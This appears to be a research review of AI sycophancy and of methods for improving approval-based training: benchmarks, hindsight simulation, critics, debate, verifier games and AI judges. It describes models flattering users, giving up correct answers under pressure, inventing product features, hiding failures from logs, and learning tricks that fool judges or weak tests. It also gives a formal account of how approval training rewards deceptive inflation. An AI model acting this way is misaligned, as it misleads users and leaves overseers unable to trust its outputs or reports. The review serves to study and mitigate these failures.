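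The two results roughly match, which is reassuring because real users don't stick to a fixed set of test conversations. But OpenAI chose both measures, and readers can't tell from a single score whether the model praised people less, gave in less, or both. GPT-4o was also easy to improve on. It was the most sycophantic model in the first results from ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy, according to the market research firm EMARKETER. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 remains substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, despite OpenAI's changes.

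Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 on its own automated tests. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests published with its release, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, roughly the opposite fault. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable, since each used its own conversations and scoring.

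### Resisting a single objection

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the setups of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect by model release date, then divided the trend's value for September 2026 by the effect's size in the original paper. They call a finding expired if the result is a fifth or less. For example, a finding that models gave up 50% of their right answers would expire once the trend fell to 10%.

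By this standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models tend to abandon correct answers when challenged. An expired finding may still hold for particular models, because the classification depends on a trend across the whole group.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found a smaller improvement under heavier pressure. Parikh tested 38 models in scenes with four user turns. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note or wants praise for quitting to become a day trader. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23%. Newer models also differ from older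 ones in size and price, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of changes in training.

Parikh also tested whether models agree more when a user invites agreement. The questions had two defensible answers, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh gave each model a neutral version of each question and a version with a tag, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The table shows how much the tag changed the rate of agreement in three model families.

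| Family | Early models (points) | Recent models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 | −28 |
| Claude | +7 | −32 |
| Qwen | +16 | −11 |

Parikh accurately describes this as growing resistance, but resistance isn't the same as independence from the user's wording. Neither name is correct, so a model that ignored the wording would score about zero, and the early GPT and Claude models were closer to zero than the recent ones are. Users now influence the answer in the opposite direction, at least with this wording.

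When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral version in all 45 models tested, by an average of 19.6 points. Parikh points out that "maybe" also weakens the claim, making it easier to accept, so some of that rise may be reasonable. But the contrast between the two wordings suggests that newer models have learned to resist particular ways of asking for agreement. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, by contrast, models were more sycophantic toward users who sounded more certain.

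Coding agents, which edit files and run programs for a user, can also be sycophantic. Parikh had a user insist on something that the project's own documentation contradicted, and counted how often each agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. In six replies each, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this, while OpenAI's Codex did it every time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in another tool. Six replies are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the all-or-nothing results are hard to attribute to chance.

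### When the user keeps arguing

Real users who disagree may object more than once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is confidently mistaken and never concedes. Each turn, the simulated user read the tested model's last reply and wrote a new one-sentence argument, choosing from 24 tactics. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapsed, which meant asserting the user's false premise in its own voice and without conditions. Partial concessions didn't count as collapse.

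The researchers used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype.

| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

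The false-premise figures include the questions that the model never answered correctly, which were between 2% and 8% depending on the model. In almost all of the collapses, therefore, the model abandoned a correct answer it had already given.

These numbers are mostly compatible with Queen and Zou's finding. GPT-5.6 Terra started with the right position on 98 questions and had abandoned 23 of them after four challenges, which is about 6% per challenge. Such a model would look nearly immune in a test with a single objection. At that rate, it would have abandoned nearly 80 of the 98 after 24 challenges. It abandoned 63, so it gave in somewhat less often on the questions that remained.

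The 25-turn figures may be too high, however. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. A conversation ends at the first reply judged to be a collapse, so a single wrong verdict can make a firm model fail. If Sonnet 5 mistook 1% of firm replies for collapses, about 21% of conversations with only firm replies would be marked as failures within 24 challenges. A sample of 100 verdicts is too small to rule out that error rate. In one row of the table, Sonnet 5 was also judging its own model's answers.

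Counting replies instead of conversations gives much lower numbers. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which a user repeated the same false statement many times. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. A model with an independent 5% chance of affirming it in each response would still do so at least once in 72% of 25-turn conversations. Some of the models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement. Tang's team couldn't observe a model go back to rejecting a statement, because their conversations stopped at the first collapse.

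Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic in Tang's experiment, weakening the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them. Extended reasoning didn't obviously help. Among the small Olmo 3 models, the version that reasons before answering collapsed about as often as the ordinary version on false premises (88% versus 90%) and more often on stereotypes (62% versus 44%).

The correct position still appeared in the model's reasoning in 50 to 89% of the collapses analyzed, among models whose reasoning the researchers could read. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that detection is electromagnetic, then agreed with the user on turn 12. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply did not contain one.

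Tang and colleagues infer that the model chooses to please the user. The traces are good evidence that the model still had the right answer, but weaker evidence about why it gave a different one. In the earlier experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, a user's false belief swayed models about as much when only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user.

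### From GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the app people use

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of ChatGPT in conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. A language model again played the user, for 20 turns. Research assistants copied its messages into the ChatGPT app by hand, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. The team ran 14 opening prompts on both models through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

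In the app, GPT-4o's severity-weighted rate of harmful behaviors was three times GPT-5's. These behaviors included overt praise, treating delusions as true, raising the emotional stakes and giving harmful advice. GPT-5 improved much less at the corresponding good behaviors, such as pushing back or calming the user down. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 remains sycophantic and rarely pushes back.

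The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 looked larger in the API than in the app. Compared with the app versions, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly in the API, and GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. A researcher using only the API would have found a roughly sixfold or greater difference between the two models. This mismatch is more troubling because OpenAI provides these API versions specifically so that people can evaluate the models behind the app.

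The researchers also tested one API version twice, two months apart, and its behavior completely reversed even though OpenAI had kept the same name. A score for a named model may therefore describe something users can no longer access, and a gradual trend in such scores may partly reflect when people ran the tests.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists the likely reasons for such differences, including hidden instructions and moderation filters that companies add to their apps. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved some of the model's results.

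Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT in the app, but they used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next. As a result, their tests didn't cover how ChatGPT behaves when it has notes about the user. Jain and colleagues found that such notes can make a model more agreeable.

### Praise, comfort and advice

Queen and Zou's study found that models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preference, which Sharma's team at Anthropic had described in 2023, had grown stronger. Another form of sycophancy, giving up correct answers when challenged, had largely disappeared. The Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) overstates the result on praise by presenting it as a general growth in sycophancy.

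One would expect this split if developers mostly trained on questions with known answers, but Queen and Zou didn't examine the models' training.

Most of the evidence on personal advice concerns how sycophantic models are, not how they have changed. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) tested seven models on material from two Reddit communities, one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one where they post unpopular opinions. Each model saw the same material once as an account of somebody else and once as the user's own story or opinion. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the material was presented as the user's own. The effect grew when the user seemed upset, especially if they seemed lonely or distressed.

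Many of these answers were noncommittal rather than endorsing the user. A benchmark that counts open approval would miss this, and might record an improvement if a newer model replaced "you were right" with "there are many sides to this". That would be a small example of what the theorists feared, a correction that favors behavior people are less likely to catch. Nobody has shown that this happened, since Rajtmajer compared two ways of presenting a story, not generations of models.

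Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compare models over time in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote 60 opening messages in which a person faces a decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and says which way they are leaning. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy. This counts against the worry that competition would make models steadily more flattering, but it isn't evidence that sycophancy has declined.

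Users may not want more sycophancy, either. In the same paper, 1,500 people discussed such decisions with either an ordinary model or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model already raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. People preferred approval in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but the alternative there was a model instructed to condemn their conduct. Both results make sense if people like about as much validation as current models already give.

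The ordinary model's slanted advice also did less harm than most researchers expected. It brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, whereas 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted it would drive them apart. The advice apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh its slant. Most of the decisions were economic, and people may react differently to advice about a family quarrel.

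### Why one model can rank first and last

Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The two benchmarks used different versions of Gemini, which may explain part of the reversal, but they also measure different behavior. SycEval uses factual rebuttals, while ELEPHANT measures whether a model validates the user, softens its guidance, accepts the user's account of the situation, and takes the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. A model could easily be blunt about people's behavior and still give in on a medical question when someone cites a source.

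Even within one test, models can rank differently depending on how the user challenges them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge 240 short moral stories. The user then either stated the opposite verdict or expressed doubt without offering one. As a control, they deleted the user's line and asked the model to answer again. The table shows how much more often models changed their verdicts than in the control, in percentage points, after a fairly confident opinion and after a mild expression of doubt.

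| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across the models, the average correlation between the two kinds of ranking was −0.01, so how easily an opinion sways a model is almost no guide to how it handles doubt. The two Sonnet models are especially interesting because one replaced the other. Sonnet 5 is much firmer than Sonnet 4.6 when a user expresses doubt, and much more easily moved when the user states an opinion. Anthropic's description of its sycophancy as markedly improved fits the second column of numbers but not the first. (The stories have no official right answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.)

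Opinions influenced models far more when the models were unsure. On ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdicts varied between attempts, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 percentage points, compared with 25.5 across all the stories. But opposing opinions had no effect on Claude Opus 5's verdicts, however unsure it was. This may reflect independence or stubbornness, and the test can't distinguish them because its stories have no right answers.

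A newer model can give in to users less often overall just because it is unsure less often. Suppose two models both give in 50% of the time on questions they are unsure about and 5% of the time on the rest. If the older model is unsure about 30% of the questions, it gives in 18.5% of the time overall. If the newer one is unsure about only 10%, it gives in 9.5% of the time. The rate has nearly halved, but users can sway the newer model just as easily when it is unsure. Some of the progress on factual tests probably reflects greater knowledge. Users still get fewer wrong answers, but they benefit least on the difficult questions where they most need an independent opinion.

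The rate at which a model changes its answers also mixes good changes with bad ones. Huang and Zhang found that, when challenged on arithmetic problems, one model reworked them and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without recomputing anything. Both would score high on a test that only counts changes. Models also change answers when no one objects. Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on some of the arithmetic, and a test with no control would count those changes as sycophancy.

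Many published results are out of date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), which covers 1,864 studies comparing language models, found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the evaluations concerned models at least a year old. None of the independent tests described here includes either of the newest releases, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both from November 2026.

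Models may also recognize the tests. Parikh warns that a fixed public set of questions can end up in training data, and "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" must be among the most familiar test lines. A model that recognized it might stand firm there but give in to a real user who expressed the same doubt in other words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a reason for caution about the company's alignment results. OpenAI adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

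It is unknown how much this distorts sycophancy scores in particular. Conlon and Schwardmann concluded that awareness of the research setting couldn't explain their results, but their messages read like ordinary requests for advice. A bare objection to a multiple-choice answer is much easier to recognize as a test, and a disproportionate share of the evidence that models have improved comes from such tests.

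## Helping raters see more, or replacing their judgment

Developers have made most of their progress on questions with known answers, where they can check whether a model was right to agree. For other questions they need a judge, and they can try to improve the judging in two ways. They can give raters more information, such as the consequences of an answer, a list of its flaws or an opposing argument, or they can replace the raters with an AI model or a program.

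### Rating an answer after its consequences

The shopping assistants learned to invent product features because customers rated the service before finding out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues tested a remedy they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the conversation, the simulated customer picks a product, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution. The customer compares the two services only after this simulation.

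Even an inaccurate simulation can weaken the incentive to lie. Under immediate feedback, the assistant earns reward by making the customer expect a good purchase. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, a false claim about 8K resolution can't change its output. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys, so it could learn to steer people toward purchases the simulator overrates.

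To test the method on people, the researchers had 200 participants shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants chose questions from a menu and read replies the model had written in advance.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
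| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the two assistants by asking customers on the spot would have found them about equally good, with the misleading one slightly ahead.

In this study, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, but people who bought nothing got no further information. Feedback collected that way wouldn't penalize an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do something similar when a filter stopped it from lying. Shopping is also unusually easy to simulate, because a table lists each product's features. Simulating a family quarrel would require guessing how a relative would react, and unearned praise for a poem may have no later consequence to simulate.

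*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model on real outcomes instead of raters' judgments. The model sees only the information available up to a certain date, predicts whether an event will happen by a later one, and is rewarded according to what actually happened. The outcomes are already known, so nobody has to wait for them. This method suits forecasts better than advice, because records might show how things went after a woman stopped speaking to her brother, but not how they would have gone if she had called him.

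### Critics that point out errors

A critic is a model that describes the flaws in an answer for the rater to consider. OpenAI researchers led by Saunders showed in 2022 that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to critique.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This is direct evidence that raters had approved faulty answers in a real training set, and that an aid can expose some of them.

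The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic finds 16 of them but invents a bug in 8 of the 80 sound programs. A third of its warnings are then false, and the rater has to work out which ones. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while reporting fewer imaginary ones, so people can filter out some of the mistakes. But the researchers trained the critics with RLHF, which rewards critiques that raters find convincing, so a critic has much the same incentive to mislead as the model it reviews.

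An aid can also make raters stop checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Keeping the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and giving people the other 280 cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%. If the same 280 cases went to people both times, the evidence raised their accuracy on those cases from 71% to about 85%.

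When the assistant also showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, raters relied on it too much. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

People benefit from an AI's correct suggestions more easily than they notice its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5 mini had little confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The smaller gain matters more for approval training, because the danger is that raters reward a model's convincing mistakes.

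Critics can help AI judges in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed and defended an answer, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weighted recognizing right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

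In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself after the critic gave an opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest testing beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. Letting the two sides rebut each other added nothing beyond the first critique.

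### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues hoped that a judge who can't evaluate an answer directly could still follow an argument about it. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024, including one by Khan and others, in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

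Elasky and colleagues point out two qualifications to those results. First, the clearest gains came from tests where the debaters could quote a story that the judge couldn't read, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying evidence. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story. Second, a consultant forced to defend answers it wouldn't have chosen is an artificially poor adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hiding a text from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debates.

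| Judge and aid | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The rise of 16 points for individuals overstates what debate achieved. About half the participants started with a false belief, and this group began below the 50% that guessing would give. Its percentages imply about 92 people, so the margin of error on the final 57.6% is roughly 10 points either way. Debate clearly moved people away from their mistakes, but it isn't clear that it made them more accurate than guessing. The voting result is stronger evidence that it did, though the researchers got that result by regrouping participants from other parts of the experiment.

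The AI judges also often gave in when they were outnumbered. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, a judge in the minority switched sides 53.8% of the time, and a judge in the majority only 5.1%. Forcing a consensus made the panels less accurate, and Carro and colleagues got better results by letting judges vote independently.

Persuasive style still sways people when an opponent can object. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that rhetorical manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary arguments would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever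 works on the judge. Debate has one advantage over rating a single answer, because both debaters can learn the same tricks, which may partly cancel out.

### Training on debates

The original proposal was to train models on debates, but most experiments have only tested whether debates help a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception. It found that a judge became more accurate as the debaters were trained to win, while consultants trained to persuade the same judge mostly learned to repeat their quotations.

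In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Google DeepMind with full reinforcement learning. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style math problems, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

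| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Same judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. Its larger benefit was stability. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge's, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got shorter and more superficial.

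These figures also give some support to unaided approval. The model started a little below the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, so the judge alone produced more than half of the improvement that the automatic check did. However, the reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall, so a developer would need known answers to stop at the peak, and a developer who had them would train on them instead.

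Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, the usual format in approval training. With this format, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

The critic soon learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, and it learned to do that instead. It made up quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. Giving the solver a second turn undid much of that damage, so rebuttals may help more in training with a weak judge than they did in Elasky and colleagues' one-off tests.

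In debate, a judge's approval still supplies the reward, so this result counts partly in favor of approval training. But approval alone was not enough, because the same judge ended up rewarding wrong answers on the same problems when nobody argued the other side. The researchers tested only mathematics, so it is unknown whether a critic would help as much with personal advice. They consider persuasive or sycophantic arguments harder to detect where no objective answer exists.

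### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train the model to write answers that a weaker judge can verify, instead of improving the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that fooled it, then retrained the verifier and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions.

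The same people became *less* accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions. Wen and colleagues unintentionally produced a similar effect by training a model to convince a weak judge. Kirchner and colleagues could train two different kinds of model because they knew which solutions were correct and rewarded only one model for being right. The method therefore requires known answers during training, and it works for other questions only if the model continues to write checkable solutions for them.

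Making answers checkable can also reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form a verifier can check. The system kept its accuracy, but nobody has yet measured whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### AI judges with written principles

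In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles, and its choices train the reward model. An AI judge doesn't get tired or have a personal stake in the answer, and its principles can explicitly forbid flattery. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found results similar to those of training on human comparisons. These findings are a reason to use the cheaper method, but they don't suggest that it removes the failures of human approval. One reward model trained on AI choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight, and preference data written by an AI can pass on sycophancy even when no judge selected for it.

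AI judges also have biases that careful instructions don't remove. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two designs for a machine learning experiment, one of them with a planted flaw. The models often missed the flaw, and their choices depended on the order of the designs. They also favored specific detail and conventional practice, even when these made the design invalid. Human raters make a similar mistake when they reward dense, confident answers.

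A stronger judge may only make the exploitation harder to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a large OpenAI model score answers and trained smaller judges to imitate its scoring. They then used the smaller judges to train chat models and had the large model grade the results. The scoring instructions emphasized accuracy and helpfulness, and the researchers had added a rule against answers designed to win points.

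When the small judges scored without reasoning first, their scores for the chat model kept rising while the large model's grades fell, so the problem was visible. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large model's grades rose too. The researchers then read the answers and found that one of the chat models had learned a formula that misled judges and was of no use to the person asking. The formula also worked on another OpenAI model that judged a public benchmark, where the small chat model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against a much more capable model.

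This experiment is among the best evidence for the theorists' prediction that corrections will favor failures that are harder to detect. Improving the judge produced a dishonest model whose failures got past a stronger judge than the one it had trained against, although people noticed them easily once they looked. All the judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures would fool people.

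### Automatic checks

The advantage of automatic checks in Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy a developer loses by relying on a judge, even one helped by a critic. Automatic checks don't use approval, so their advantage can't count as a success for approval training.

A check rewards only what it measures. Wen and colleagues rewarded programming models for passing two easy tests, and the models learned to write faulty programs that passed them. More tests would catch many of these faults. A proof checker leaves even less room for error because it examines every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

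A model can also reach the correct final answer without doing what the question asked. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a science problem by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on a number, when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step is valid and the answer is right, so developers still need a judge to determine whether the model did the intended work, and the judges disagree. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, AI auditors from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26% for shortcuts of this kind, while one from OpenAI flagged 46%.

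Most conversations offer nothing for a program to check, and even Olmo 3's final stage relied on an AI judge for general chat.

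## The argument that approval training has a built-in limit

Where a program cannot check an answer, somebody's judgment still has to supply the reward. Aids such as critics and debate can improve that judgment, but some researchers think no improvement will be enough. Their argument has four premises:

1. The reward follows what judges believe about an answer, whether or not the belief is true.
2. Judges sometimes cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good.
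3. Optimization finds those cases, because a bad answer that looks good can earn more than an honest one.
4. Corrections reach only the errors that someone detects.

If all four premises hold, approval training will leave some errors in place, and stronger optimization will tend to add more errors that judges miss. The early forecasts by Cotra and by Ngo and colleagues relied on much the same reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on the model intending anything. It also doesn't establish how many errors will remain, so it is consistent with a model that misleads people every hour or one that does so once a year.

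The premise about reward is close to a definition of approval training. Developers can avoid it only by adding rewards that don't depend on human judgment, such as automatic checks. The other three premises are easier to dispute.

### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns part of this argument into a theorem. It considers a policy that acts over several steps, such as a software agent working on someone's computer. The rater sees only some of what happens, perhaps a log file, and has to guess the rest. Each run of the agent has a true value and an apparent value. The apparent value is the average true value of the runs that the rater thinks could have produced that log, weighted by how likely each one seems.

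If raters compare runs by apparent value, then training on enough comparisons leads to the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues measure how far raters misjudge a policy with two averages over its runs:

overestimation error = average of max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = average of max(0, true value − apparent value)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average apparent value and a larger overestimation error than a reference policy. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower average true value. For example, a PhD student would be overjustifying if they spent all of an hour-long weekly meeting reporting on past work when 15 minutes would do. The adviser would be better informed, but they would have no time left to discuss what the student should do next.

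The theorem compares a policy that is best by true value with one that is best by apparent value. It assumes that neither policy is best by both measures and that the same events always produce the same log. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. That difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the overestimation error must rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both.

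The same result applies to DPO, because DPO fits an implicit reward to the same comparisons. The theorem compares the trained policy with the best possible policy, not with the starting model, so it doesn't imply that training makes a model worse. A policy that inflates its results can still be a large improvement on the starting model.

### An agent that hides its failures

Suppose developers are choosing between two policies for a software agent. The honest policy completes 60% of its tasks, and its log shows every failure. The hiding policy completes only 50%, but it suppresses error messages, so its log is always clean.

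| | Honest policy | Hiding policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60% | 50% |
| Failures visible in the log | 40% | 0% |
| Failures hidden from the log | 0% | 50% |
| Approval from a rater who trusts clean logs | 60% | 100% |
| Average score from a rater who knows errors can be hidden | 0.41 | 0.69 |

A rater who trusts clean logs approves every run of the hiding policy, so training favors it. The result is deceptive inflation: apparent value rises from 0.6 to 1 while true value falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the overestimation error rises from 0 to 0.5.

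Warning the rater that agents can hide errors does not solve the problem. Suppose the rater also knows that half the logs come from each policy. Across 100 runs of each, 160 logs are clean, and 110 of those come from successful runs, so the rater gives every clean log a score of 0.69 and every visible failure a score of 0. The hiding policy still scores much higher, because the rater discounts the honest policy's clean logs just as much and also marks down its visible failures. Knowing which policy wrote each log would fix the ranking, since the rater would then score the honest policy at 0.6 and the hiding one at 0.5. Lang and colleagues confirm that apparent and true value coincide for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy, but they call that case unrealistic.

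Suspicion works better if the rater treats a hidden failure as worse than an open one. In Lang and colleagues' own example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the agent either skipped it or failed and hid the error. An open failure costs 5 points compared with skipping, and hiding it costs a further *r* points. When the installation is worth attempting, training favors hiding as long as

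suspicion < 5 / (5 + r)

where suspicion is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. With no extra penalty, any rater who is less than certain encourages hiding. With a penalty of 5 points, suspicion has to exceed 50% to stop it, and with a penalty of 20 points it has to exceed 20%. The researchers' simulations switched behavior exactly where the formula predicts.

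Suspicion can also do harm. If the installation will probably fail, the agent should skip it. But a rater suspicious enough to deter the agent from hiding failures also distrusts an agent that honestly skipped the step. Training then favors attempting the installation anyway, so that the log shows what happened. Telling raters to be more skeptical can therefore replace hidden failures with this second fault, called overjustification.

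### Working backwards from a rater's beliefs

Developers could instead leave the rater alone and correct the learning algorithm. If the algorithm knows what the rater believes on seeing each kind of log, it can work backwards from the scores to what the rater values. In the invented example, the scores show that a visible failure is worth 0 and that

0.69 × (value of a success) + 0.31 × (value of a hidden failure) = 0.69

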